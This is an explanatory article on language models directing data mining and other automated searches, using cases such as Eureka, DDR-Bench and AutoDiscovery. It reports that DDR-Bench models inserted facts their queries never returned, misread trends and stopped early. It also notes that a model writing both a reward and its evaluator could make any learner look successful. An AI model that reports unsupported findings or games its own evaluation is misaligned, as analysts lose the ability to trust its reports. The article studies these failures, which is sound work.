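# Language models that direct data mining and other automated search, and the oversight they need

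## What is a data-mining engine, and why would it need direction?

Data mining is the automated search of large data sets for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, such as a combination of symptoms that goes with a disease or a pair of products that customers tend to buy together. The program that searches is the engine. In some recent systems, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses what the engine should examine next. A model in this role is a strategist, and its suggestions are proposals. The engine carries out each proposal and returns a result. Models also direct searches outside data mining, for example by picking genes for a laboratory screen or programs for an automated search to try.

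People made these choices long before language models existed, and they still make most of them. What a language model could add depends on how much the engine's own computation already determines.

### Groups, conditions and a score

Subgroup discovery is a branch of data mining whose mechanics are easy to see. Atzmueller's review of the field, *Subgroup Discovery*, describes its aim as finding descriptions of subsets of a data set that behave unusually with respect to some property of interest. The data form a table with one row per individual and one column per attribute. A condition fixes the value of one attribute, for instance "diabetes = yes", and several conditions joined by "and" pick out a group. The target is the column the analyst wants to understand. The engine gives each group a numerical quality score, ranks the groups by score, and returns the best ten or twenty.

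Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, with 40 yes/no attributes for each, such as whether the patient lives alone, has diabetes, or takes ten or more medicines. The target is readmission within 30 days of discharge, which happened to 1,500 patients, or 15 percent. The engine looks for groups of patients with an unusually high readmission rate.

With 40 attributes there are 80 possible conditions. The conditions in a pair or a set of three must all use different attributes, since no patient both has and lacks diabetes. If the analyst allows up to three conditions, the counts are as follows.

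| Conditions in the group | Ways to choose the attributes | Yes/no settings | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 | 4 | 3,120 |
| 3 | 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 | 8 | 79,040 |
| Total | | | 82,240 |

Those 82,240 groups are the search space, the set of all groups the engine could examine. The space grows quickly with the number of attributes. With 100 two-valued attributes and the same limit of three conditions, there are over 1.3 million groups. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) use that figure in *Divisi* to explain why their tool avoids listing every group. Without a limit on the number of conditions, the 40 hospital attributes alone would allow about 12 quintillion groups.

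A popular quality score is weighted relative accuracy, which Bach (2024), in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, explains as the product of a group's generality and its deviation from the average:

score = (n / N) × (p − p₀)

Here n is the number of patients in the group, N the number in the whole table, p the share of the group that came back and p₀ the share overall. Suppose 800 patients live alone and take ten or more medicines, and 30 percent of them came back. The group's score is 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.012. A group of 50 patients, of whom 60 percent came back, scores only 0.005 × 0.45 = 0.00225. Some scores don't include group size, and those would rank the smaller group higher.

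Whoever picks the score decides how to weigh a large, mild pattern against a small, dramatic one. For this reason, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, object to combining size and deviation into one number. They propose finding the group that deviates most at any minimum size the user chooses. A hospital, for example, might want a group large enough for a future clinical trial. Their method is a clear improvement for users who have a size in mind, but someone still has to choose that size.

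### Searching everything without scoring everything

An exhaustive search guarantees that no group it leaves out scores higher than any it returns, but it doesn't have to score every group to do this. Many engines compute an optimistic estimate, which is an upper bound on the score of any narrower group formed by adding conditions to the current one. If that bound is below the lowest score on the list of best groups so far, the engine skips all those narrower groups.

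Suppose the engine is to return ten groups, and the tenth-best so far scores 0.005. It then reaches the condition "needs an interpreter = yes", which covers 200 patients, 40 of whom came back. The best any narrower group could do is keep those 40 and drop the other 160. It would score 0.004 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.0034, too low for the list. Adding one condition to "needs an interpreter = yes" gives 78 narrower groups and adding two gives 2,964, so one multiplication lets the engine skip 3,042 groups. The bound is "tight" because a set of exactly those 40 patients would reach it, whether or not any combination of conditions describes that set. An engine can also run faster by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Efficiently Discovering Locally Exceptional yet Globally Representative Subgroups* (2017) describes a variant in which the user picks a factor below 1, the engine prunes more, and the result scores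 at least that fraction of the true best.

Where even this takes too long, engines use rules of thumb. The most common is beam search, which keeps the best groups (say, 20), extends each by every available condition, keeps the best 20 of the results, and repeats until nothing improves. Beam search can miss a good group whose separate conditions look unremarkable, but in practice the loss is often small. On 27 data sets, Bach compared several such methods with a solver that searches for the exact optimum. The rules of thumb found groups of similar quality and ran roughly 10 to 100 times faster.

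For a table like the hospital's, then, computation is not the obstacle. The trouble lies in what the ranking takes for granted.

### What the computation leaves open

Nothing in the table marks readmission as the column that matters. The same records could be used to study length of stay or deaths. Atzmueller describes how physicians in a Berlin hospital used subgroup discovery on their ultrasound documentation. Some of their questions were medical, such as whether one pathological state is more frequent when certain others are present. Another was whether a particular physician documents some diagnosis more or less often than average. Someone has to choose which question to study before a score can rank the groups.

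The choice of attributes matters as much. Suppose one of the 40 columns records whether the hospital opened a second admission file within the month. That column would rank first but be useless to the doctors, because the hospital opens the second file when a patient comes back. An engine computes the same result whatever the column is called, so it would not flag the problem.

Real tables make this harder because they have so many columns. One data scientist whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed had been measuring disparities in medical records that contained thousands of diagnosis codes. The data scientist's team searched the literature and kept only the codes already known to show disparities. This is a defensible way to narrow the search, but it misses disparities that nobody has written about. Another of the three experts they interviewed, by contrast, wanted automatic suggestions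 to get a "less biased view of the data".

The engine's results also need filtering. *Experiences with Knowledge Discovery Paradigms* (Klösgen, 1999) gives the example of a mail-order company looking for products that customers buy together. Products on the same page of the catalogue sell together for an uninteresting reason, and the engine will report them unless someone supplies a rule that excludes them.

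### From discovery assistants to interactive tools

Klösgen was writing about Explora, a system he developed at the German National Research Center for Information Technology. The title of his earlier chapter, *EXPLORA* (Klösgen, 1996), describes it as a "discovery assistant". "Assistant" is accurate, because the user had to choose one of some 30 types of pattern, then the target, the attributes, the part of the data to search and the search strategy. Klösgen said bluntly that nobody could simply type "Find me everything interesting in this dataset", and he saw little potential for the system to choose these settings intelligently by itself. Explora was also limited by speed, since searching a space of 100,000 groups took around 10 hours on a Macintosh. The hospital example would have taken a working day, while a current laptop needs seconds.

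*Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (Gamberger and Lavrač, 2011; first published in 2002) gives the best account of what a human director contributes. It used records of 238 patients from a cardiovascular institute in Zagreb, about half of them with coronary heart disease. A medical expert reviewed 15 to 20 of the engine's rules for each stage of diagnosis, and asked for shorter rules and for none that relied on expensive or unreliable laboratory tests. Medical history and physical examination alone produced no rules that interested the expert until the analysts, following the expert's understanding of the disease, split the patients by sex.

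The expert chose five groups, including men over 46 with a family history of the disease. None of the five rules was among those with the best trade-off between patients caught and false alarms, though all came close. One of the best rules combined five measurements, including uric acid and glucose. The expert preferred rules with at most three features, all cheap to measure and connected in ways that made medical sense.

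Among 70 new people from the same hospital, the five groups together caught about 90 percent of those with the disease. But the family-history rule also flagged 78 percent of the men without it, up from 27 percent in the original data. The 78 percent figure is shaky because the new sample included only 20 people without the disease. Even so, a rule that makes sense to an expert can raise many false alarms.

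Later tools made the exchange between user and engine quicker. *VIKAMINE* (Atzmueller and Lemmerich, 2011) presents an open-source program for subgroup discovery with medical and technical uses, one of several that let the user steer the search through a graphical interface. Some researchers then tried to fit the engine to the user's preferences. *Exploiting complex pattern features for interactive pattern mining* (Hien, Loudni and colleagues, 2022) describes a shift from having users set constraints beforehand and sift through the results afterwards to showing them a few patterns, asking them to rank these, and fitting the quality score to the ranking. Divisi, the 2025 tool, lets a data scientist reweight several scores and edit a rule while watching the numbers change. With all of these tools, the user still has to supply the knowledge of what the columns mean.

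### What a language model could contribute

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text by adjusting its internal numbers so that the words that actually come next receive as high a probability as possible. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025) writes this objective as a formula. To predict medical text well, the model has to learn a good deal of medicine. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

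A language model can use the column names, which the engine ignores. It can flag that a second admission file comes after the readmission it seems to predict, or suggest looking at medicines and living arrangements together. It can also work through thousands of diagnosis codes without the fatigue a person would feel, and it costs less than a cardiologist. Which of the analyst's decisions it can take over in a working system is a separate question.

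An experiment with shopping data illustrates how the two kinds of program complement each other. In *DiSARM*, Liu and Kashima (2026) worked with association rules, which are closely related to subgroups and take the form "customers who buy A also tend to buy B". An engine mined the rules and filtered out unreliable ones. The language model GPT-5.1 then rated how surprising each remaining rule was, and a further step removed near-duplicates to leave ten. A second model, from another company, scored the final lists from 1 (obvious) to 5, and its scores correlated fairly well with human scores (0.72).

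On 3.3 million grocery orders from the delivery service Instacart, three standard statistical scores produced lists that the judge rated 1.00 for surprise, the lowest possible score. The combined system reached 2.00, a real but modest gain, and all its rules held up on orders the researchers had set aside. On a smaller retail data set, its surprise rating rose to 2.78, but only 74 percent of its rules held up, compared with at least 92 percent for the purely statistical lists.

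Liu and Kashima also tried doing without the engine. They showed the model a sample of transactions as a table and asked it directly for surprising rules. The ratings rose to between 3.38 and 4.28 on the three data sets, but the share of rules that passed a significance test on held-out transactions fell to 44 percent on Instacart, 10 percent on the retail data and 2 percent on a third set of groceries. The model was at a disadvantage because a sample hides rare patterns that only the full data can reveal, and some of the rules that failed may be real but too rare to confirm. An engine that counts first can drop unconfirmed rules before anyone rates them for surprise.

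### Chance findings

Counting can also mislead, because a group may differ from the average by luck. Suppose the engine reports a group of 100 hospital patients of whom 22 came back, when the average would be 15. Analysts usually judge whether luck could explain the difference with a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the conditions that define the group had nothing to do with the target.

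*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that looks for groups on which a prediction program does unusually well or badly. It follows the definition of a p-value almost literally, drawing 1,000 random subsets with the same size and mix of outcomes as the group and calculating the share that score at least as high. For the 100 hospital patients, the p-value is about 0.04, which means that about four in every hundred random draws of 100 patients would contain 22 or more who came back.

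Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. When no real pattern exists, a test still has about a 5 percent chance of meeting this threshold, which is called a false positive. That risk seems tolerable for a single test.

If we shuffle the readmission column, any link between the 40 attributes and readmission disappears. An engine that tests all 82,240 groups should still report about 82,240 × 0.05 = 4,112 significant findings, all of them false. Because the groups overlap heavily, false positives come in clusters, and a single run may produce many more or far fewer than this average. Looking only at the top of the ranking does not help, since the luckiest ten groups out of 82,240 will look much more convincing than 22 patients in 100. Klösgen also warned that, with lists this long, users can pick out the findings that confirm their prejudices.

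## Which decisions can the language model take?

An analyst who sets up the hospital search makes some decisions before the engine runs and others after it finishes. A language model could take over five of them: naming candidates for the engine to test, changing the search space, setting the score, dividing the budget, and interpreting the results. The budget is the fixed number of tests, evaluations or dollars a run may use.

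How much each decision matters depends on whether the engine can finish its search. An exhaustive engine covers all 82,240 groups of patients. If a strategist suggests starting with patients who live alone, the engine may skip more groups and finish sooner, but it returns the same ten groups. A sampling engine tests only part of its search space, because the space is too large or each test takes too many resources. A suggestion can then determine whether the engine reaches a good candidate before its resources run out.

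| Decision | Hospital example | Exhaustive engine | Sampling engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming candidates | Test patients who live alone and take many medicines | Same results, perhaps sooner | Different groups get tested |
| Changing the search space | Drop 25 columns, or add one | Different groups can appear | Different groups can appear, and the budget covers more or less of the space |
| Setting the score | Give small groups more weight | Different ranking | Different ranking, and the search heads elsewhere |
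| Dividing the budget | Spend half the tests on medicines | No effect if the search finishes | Different groups get tested |
| Interpreting results | Report three of the ten groups and explain them | Different report | Different report |

### Naming candidates

Good suggestions can reduce the amount of search needed in automated theorem proving. A prover writes proofs in a formal language, and a program called Lean accepts or rejects each one. The prover can't try every possible proof, so it tries a sample.

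*PROOFCOMPASS* (Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small specialised prover, DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5, with general models from Google's Gemini family. A general model first writes a proof in English, and the prover then makes 16 attempts, guided by a summary of that proof. If they all fail, a program collects the intermediate claims, or lemmas, from the failed proofs, and the general model chooses up to five that look correct and useful. The prover then tries to prove each of these lemmas and to derive the theorem from them.

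With 32 attempts per problem, the combination proved 52.5 percent of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition and undergraduate exercises, while the prover alone proved 50.0 percent. With 128 attempts, the results were 55.3 and 51.6 percent. The combination therefore did slightly better with 32 attempts than the prover alone did with 128. That difference is only about two of the 244 test problems, so the gain is in needing fewer attempts. But Wischermann and colleagues count only calls to the prover as attempts, so the comparison leaves out the general model's work. Larger provers were also well ahead by then, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already solved 88.9 percent of the problems.

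A bad lemma only wastes some of the prover's attempts, since Lean rejects a wrong proof wherever the idea came from. Data mining has no equivalent of Lean, and a group of patients that sounds medically plausible can pass a significance test by luck.

When candidates are slow to run, the system also needs a way to choose among the strategist's suggestions. In *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects anomalies, such as faulty parts or equipment, in several kinds of data. One model compiles a procedure from the literature and another describes the data. GPT-5 mini, in a role the researchers also call the strategist, then drafts several plans. Each plan specifies how to clean the data, which features to extract, and which detection method and settings to use. A small network called the judge, trained on 200 plans that the researchers ran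 on four other data sets, predicts how well each plan would do. Another model then turns the top-rated plan into code.

The main measure was the probability that the system ranks a random anomaly above a random normal case, so guessing scores 0.5. Across eight data sets, the full system averaged 0.83. The average fell to 0.67 without the judge, and to 0.53, barely above guessing, with only the strategist and the code-writing model. The strategist's plans were useful, but only with a good briefing beforehand and the judge to filter them afterwards. The judge can also choose badly. On photographs of tiles, it picked a plan that scored 0.70, while the system without it scored 0.79. Yu and colleagues suspect that the tile textures were too unlike the images in its training data.

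A strategist can even do worse than chance. Architecture search looks for a good design for a neural network by changing its components, training each new version and measuring its accuracy. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, ran a search of 100 designs for an image classifier in which every change swapped one component for another. When a language model chose where to make the swap and picked the replacement from eight random options, the best design classified 30.0 percent of images correctly. When random draws made both choices, the figure was 35.6 percent. (Accuracy was low throughout because each network saw the training images only once.)

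Yoshimura and colleagues' complete system therefore gives the model a smaller part in planning. An algorithm sets the broad direction of each change, and the model decides the rest, which can be a lot or very little depending on the prompt. Adding the restrictive prompts raised the best accuracy from 34.0 to 36.2 percent. The search progressed more slowly at first but did better later, which they attribute to the model's tendency to favor designs that were common in its training data. They still expect the model's knowledge to be useful when only a few trials are possible.

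This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers call the process "highly stochastic and noisy" and report no spread for these comparisons. The models were also small. Increasing their size from 4 to 32 billion parameters did not help, but none of them is nearly as capable as the strongest models of 2026.

### Changing the search space

Suppose a strategist keeps only the 15 hospital attributes that look medically relevant. The number of groups falls from 82,240 to 4,090. If readmission were unrelated to every attribute, the expected number of false positives would fall from 4,112 to about 205. But if one of the 25 discarded attributes mattered, the engine would still return its ten best groups, and nothing in the list would show that a better one was missing.

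A strategist could also widen the search space. For example, it could use the discharge date to derive a column that records whether the patient went home on a Friday. That column alone adds 6,402 groups to the original space. Some of them may be worth finding, but each is another chance for a false positive.

A derived column of this kind is called a feature, and a model can write features for another learner, such as a program that predicts which patients will come back. The model reads the column descriptions and writes code that computes the new column. The system then trains the learner with and without the feature, and keeps it if predictions improve for patients held out of the training data. This check catches useless features, but a feature built from the second admission file would pass, even though that file does not exist yet on the day of discharge.

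Automated search can also choose training settings, such as how fast a learner adjusts its internal numbers. Specialised programs called tuners have long done this. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave several tuners and language models 24 hours each to improve the training of a small language model in five-minute trials. They measured how many bits the trained model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. With the starting settings, it needed about 0.991 bits per byte.

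An open model with 27 billion parameters, restricted to 14 settings, scored 0.9904, worse than random search's 0.9873 (lower is better). The model varied the settings only about an eighth as much as random search did, in effect narrowing its own search. When the researchers let the same model rewrite the training program, a far wider space, it reached 0.9814. The best classical tuner scored 0.9768 by adjusting only the 14 settings. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, nearly matched that score by rewriting the program, reaching 0.9770.

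A wider search space also contains many more candidates that do not work. With one of Google's smaller models, 87 to 94 percent of the rewritten programs failed. Widening the space also does not require a language model. Yoshimura and colleagues used an ordinary parser to extract 1,422 network components from public code libraries, and accuracy rose from 33.2 percent with basic components to 40.8 percent with the extracted ones.

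For ordinary tables of data, hyperparameter tuning may not need a language model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared methods at matched budgets and traced the model's early lead to a good default configuration. It recommends starting a classical tuner from that default to save the cost of the model.

### Setting the score

Changing the score that ranks an exhaustive engine's results can replace the whole list, even if the search stays the same. In the grocery experiment by Liu and Kashima, one of the standard scores was lift, the number of times more often two sets of products sell together than they would by chance. On the Instacart orders, the ten rules with the highest lift averaged 73. The ten that the combined system chose, mainly by GPT-5.1's ratings of surprise, averaged about 4. Removing the model's ratings lowered the independent judge's surprise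 score from 2.00 to 1.30, so they did contribute something. But the combined system's list would have been a poor choice for a shop that wanted the strongest associations. Surprise is also subjective and culturally dependent, as Liu and Kashima note.

Language models also write the scoring rules that other programs learn from. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. For a robot hand that has to spin a pen, the reward might add points for rotation and subtract points for dropping the pen. If the penalty for dropping is too large, the program may learn to grip the pen and never spin it.

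The best-known system for writing rewards is Eureka, from 2023. GPT-4 read the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then wrote a batch of reward programs. The engine trained a learner with each one. GPT-4 then received a text summary of the training statistics and wrote an improved batch. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

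Each of Eureka's tasks came with an evaluator, the rule or program that scores a result, so Eureka did not decide what counted as success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka cannot define good performance by itself. It is also a protection, because a model that wrote both the reward and the evaluator could make almost any learner look successful.

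Eureka's successors mostly change the feedback, which is the earlier results the model sees before it proposes again. Averages can show that a robot earned few points for rotation but not that its thumb was in the way. *RDA* (2026) therefore has a model examine the robot's recorded movements to find which part of the task failed. An experiment in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) gave the model more control. GPT-6 Astra compared the trained candidates and decided how to build the next batch, with no hand-written selection rule. People still set the training algorithm, what the robot could observe and when each trial ended. The search covered only two rounds of two candidates, partly because every reward program needs its own training run.

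### Dividing the budget

Someone has to decide how many tests each line of search receives and when to stop. The nearest documented case of sharing this decision with a model is Centaur, a hybrid from the same study by Ferreira and colleagues, but the researchers set the shares of tests themselves.

Centaur builds on a classical tuner that keeps a region of promising settings and moves it towards whatever has worked. On 30 percent of trials, the language model is given the region's centre and shape, the five best results and the last 20 trials, and may replace the tuner's proposal, which it nearly always does. In one case, the model changed a proposed batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. The tuner learns from every trial, including the ones the model chose.

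With the 27-billion-parameter model, Centaur scored 0.9763, compared with 0.9785 for the tuner alone, a difference smaller than the tuner's variation between runs. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 0.9739, a more convincing improvement. When the researchers raised the 27-billion-parameter model's share to 80 percent of trials, the result worsened to 0.9902, erasing nearly all the improvement over the starting settings. The best share was 50 percent for that model and 10 percent for one with 0.8 billion parameters, but two runs at each of these shares are too few to establish exact percentages. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues describe in detail, the model had 32 percent of the trials and produced 25 percent of the improvements, so its proposals were useful but no better on average than the tuner's.

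### Interpreting results

Interpretation changes what people believe about the engine's numbers without changing the numbers themselves. If the hospital search returns patients who live alone and take many medicines, a model might write that isolation causes missed doses, even though the table has no data on doses.

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) documented errors like this with DDR-Bench, a test in which the model makes almost every decision. It receives a database and the name of one subject, such as a patient or a company, but no question. It writes its own queries, decides when to stop, and reports what it has learned. The databases cover 100 hospital patients, 91 people with wearable sensors and 100 American companies. To score the models, the researchers compiled 2,058 facts from material the models never saw, such as doctors' notes, and counted how many each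 model's findings supported.

The stronger models often made assumptions or causal claims that the data did not support. Others misread results, for example by reporting a downward trend as an upward one. In the hospital data, some models limited the number of rows a query could return, so they received an incomplete list of medicines, and then added drugs that patients with the same diagnosis usually take. Even if such a report is correct, the added drugs did not come from the query results.

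Liu and colleagues estimated how often a finding included something true that the model could not have derived from its queries. The averages for the ten models they checked ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 percent. These figures exclude false additions, so the full rate of unsupported statements must be higher.

### A free choice of what to examine

The main problem in DDR-Bench was too little exploration, rather than misreading. Liu and colleagues examined 206 missed facts by hand and attributed 58 percent of the failures to it. Some models never opened the relevant tables, often because they stopped early, and others found the right data but did not look further. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supported 47.7 percent of the facts, and no other model reached 40 percent. The leading models in the test date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, so the pattern of errors is a better guide to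 current models than the scores are.

One comparison separates choosing a question from answering it. Qwen3-Next, an open model, answered an explicit question about each fact. Its score on the company data rose to 71 percent, from 46 percent for the findings it had noted along the way and 31 percent for its final reports. On the hospital data it rose to 27 percent, from 17 percent for the noted findings and 21 percent for the reports. On the sensor data it fell slightly. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in deciding what to ask, although the comparison favors the explicit questions because they revealed exactly which facts would count.

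A model may also try unusual approaches without getting better results. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, had models build prediction programs for ten past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. They rated each solution's novelty from 0 to 4 by comparing it with the most similar of the hundreds or thousands of public human solutions. GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human solutions of gold-medal standard, but only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs would have won any medal.

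Novelty is easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. Programs written for a different competition received an average novelty score of 2.39. Within GPT-5's runs, attempts that departed further from earlier ones were no more likely to improve the result (correlation −0.02). In a task on diseased cassava leaves, GPT-5 found an unusual approach by its fourth attempt, kept refining it, and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

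These results partly conflict with those of the architecture search, where the model limited the search by staying close to familiar designs. Model size may explain part of the difference. Solutions from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family as the models in the architecture study, were about as novel as the gold medallists', and only GPT-5's were clearly more novel. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Bhushan and colleagues counted every run by the models but included only human solutions that reached medal standard. This leaves out human entrants who tried something equally strange and failed.

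## How does one complete system work?

The models in DDR-Bench often stopped before they had opened the relevant tables. AutoDiscovery, a data-mining system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has an ordinary algorithm decide when to stop. A person supplies a data set and a budget of, say, 500 hypotheses, but no question. The language model proposes hypotheses and writes programs to test them. The algorithm chooses which line of inquiry to continue and stops when the budget runs out.

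The system in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) favours lines of inquiry that have already surprised its language model. The researchers considered having the model rate how interesting or useful each hypothesis was, but they expected the ratings to be unreliable because human scientists disagree so much about these qualities. They chose Bayesian surprise instead, which measures how far new evidence moves an observer's beliefs, in this case the language model's.

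### From a plan to a result

AutoDiscovery stores a run as a tree. The data set is the root, every tested hypothesis is a node, and each new hypothesis is a child of the one it builds on. When the system adds a node, the model receives the experiments and results between that point and the root, but nothing from other branches.

Suppose the data set is the hospital table. Several copies of the model take turns, each with its own instructions. One plans an experiment, such as comparing readmission between diabetic patients who live alone and those who live with others. Another predicts the outcome, which becomes the hypothesis, perhaps that patients who live alone come back less often. A third writes a Python program, which the computer runs. If the program fails, the model can correct it, with up to six attempts in total. Other copies summarise the output and check that the program followed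 the plan. If it did not, the system allows one revised experiment. The process takes an average of 75 seconds per hypothesis.

The engines for subgroup discovery had a fixed statistical method. In AutoDiscovery, the model also writes the test, and the engine is just the Python environment that runs it. The search space therefore includes any relationship that a short program can examine, far more than 82,240 groups of patients.

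### Measuring belief

To measure the model's belief, the system asks it 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the results. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The system then adds the results to the prompt and asks 30 more times.

Let n be the number of questions in each round, k₀ the number of "true" answers before the results and k₁ the number afterwards. The system turns these counts into two curves:

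before: Beta(1 + k₀, 1 + n − k₀)

after: Beta(1 + k₀ + k₁, 1 + (n − k₀) + (n − k₁))

A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, which here are the possible values of θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The first number in the brackets is the count of answers in favour plus 1, and the second is the count of answers against plus 1. The added 1s represent a flat starting curve, on which every value of θ is equally likely. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of both, and a larger sum makes the curve narrower.

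Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the results and 27 times out of 30 afterwards. The curve moves from Beta(7, 25), with a mean of 7/32 = 0.22, to Beta(34, 28), with a mean of 34/62 = 0.55. Although 90 percent of the new answers are "true", the mean is just above one half because the 24 earlier "false" answers still count.

Agarwal and colleagues kept the old answers because the new ones alone seemed to leave out the model's prior information. When they asked GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan, its answers averaged 0.96. They then showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against. The new answers alone averaged 0.51, while combining them with the old answers gave 0.74, which seems a more sensible response to evenly balanced evidence.

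### When a surprise counts

The distance between the two curves is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = ∫₀¹ p₁(θ) ln [p₁(θ) / p₀(θ)] dθ

Here p₀(θ) is the height of the curve before the results, p₁(θ) is its height afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero when the curves are identical, and it grows as more of the new curve's weight lies where the old curve had little. For the move from Beta(7, 25) to Beta(34, 28), D is about 7.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

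A large divergence does not count as a surprise by itself. If m₀ is the mean before the results, m₁ the mean afterwards and δ a threshold, normally 0.5, the system also requires that

(m₁ − δ)(m₀ − δ) ≤ 0 and m₁ ≠ m₀

In other words, the mean must start at 0.5, end at 0.5 or cross it. With 30 questions in each round, the new mean is (1 + k₀ + k₁)/62, which reaches 0.5 when k₀ + k₁ is 30. A model that output "false" 24 times before the results must therefore output "true" at least 24 times afterwards.

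| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence (nats) | Counts as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 6 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.5 | No |
| 0 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 18.0 | No |
| 0 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 19.0 | Yes |
| 15 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.1 | Yes |

If the model's first 30 answers are unanimous, only a unanimous reversal counts. A change from 0 to 29 "true" answers does not count, even though the divergence is 18 nats. If the model starts evenly split, a single extra "true" is enough. The rule is therefore strictest when the model is most confident, which is when a contrary result would be most informative.

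The divergence also has almost no effect on the search. Each node receives a reward of 1 if the surprise counts and 0 otherwise, so the shifts of 19.0 and 0.1 nats lead to the same reward.

### Choosing the next branch

After scoring a node, the system adds the reward and one visit to the totals of every node between it and the root. It uses these totals to decide where to propose the next hypothesis. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for the board game Go use to choose moves. A Go program typically estimates the value of a move by playing out simulated games, while AutoDiscovery runs the test.

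The system rates each branch by a formula known as UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

UCT(H) = s(H) / N(H) + C × √(2 ln N(P) / N(H))

H is the hypothesis at the top of the branch, P is its parent, s(H) is the number of surprises in the branch, and N is the number of visits. The first term is the share of visits that led to a surprise. The second term, weighted by the constant C, is larger for branches the system has rarely visited.

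Suppose a parent has 14 visits and two branches. The first branch has produced 4 surprises in 10 visits, and the second has produced 1 in 3. With C = 1, the first scores 0.40 + 0.73 = 1.13 and the second scores 0.33 + 1.33 = 1.66, so the system continues with the second, less explored branch. With C = 0, it would choose the first, which has more surprises per visit.

The system also needs a rule for when to start a new branch, because the model could keep proposing hypotheses below any node forever. Under this rule, called progressive widening, a node may receive another child only while it has fewer than k × N^α children, where N is its number of visits and k and α are constants. If k and α are both 0.5, the limit after 14 visits is 1.87. The parent in the example already has two children, so the system moves down to the better-scoring one and applies the same rule there. The parent can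 take a third child once it has 17 visits.

### Tests against other searches

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery with GPT-4o on 21 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other search methods: independent proposals, a single chain in which each proposal followed from the last, a greedy search that always continued from the best node, and a beam search. AutoDiscovery produced 5 to 29 percent more surprises than the other methods and came first on 17 of the 21 data sets.

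Every competing method used GPT-4o to propose hypotheses and write code, so the gain comes from the order of the search, not from using a language model. The gain may also depend on the model. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, tree search only tied with greedy search. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates, which would leave tree search with less to improve.

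The closest thing to a loop without the model was a program that ran simple prewritten analyses on up to a million subsets of a data set in under ten minutes. A language model then only turned the results into sentences, removed duplicates and scored how surprising they were. This search found an average of 109 distinct surprises, but people had to adapt it to each data set, and Agarwal and colleagues regard its findings as shallow. They did not match its budget to AutoDiscovery's, so the comparison can't show how much the model's proposals added.

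A more basic difficulty is that the score depends on GPT-4o's predictions. Eureka's evaluators checked whether a robot had done its task, but a surprise shows only that a result differed from what GPT-4o predicted. More of the surprises came from hypotheses that lost support than from ones that gained it. Some of these losses may usefully correct the model's assumptions, but others may occur because the data set is too small to reveal a real effect. One data set, on Alzheimer's disease, yielded analyses of just 80 people.

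Agarwal and colleagues therefore also had three raters with a master's degree or a doctorate judge each of more than 500 hypotheses. Of the hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise, 67 percent also surprised the raters. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11, 15 and 21 percent, respectively. Measuring a change in the model's answers was thus a better way to find hypotheses that surprised people than asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising.

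The 67 percent figure is weaker evidence of expert opinion. The paper's "domain experts" were online participants with degrees in broad areas such as engineering or the natural sciences, while many of the data sets concerned social questions. They spent a median of 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The figure is also slightly higher than the results for raters with low, medium and high familiarity (64, 66 and 62 percent), so it cannot be a simple average of them. People rated the hypotheses from all four searches nearly the same for interest and usefulness, so Bayesian surprise had no advantage on those measures.

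In a separate check of the code, two annotators from the research team examined 175 experiments from one data set and judged that about 98 percent of the programs followed their plans. They rated a similar share of the plans as valid tests of their hypotheses. These are good results for automatically written code, but a program that follows its plan exactly can still report a pattern that arose by chance.

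### Changes in 2026

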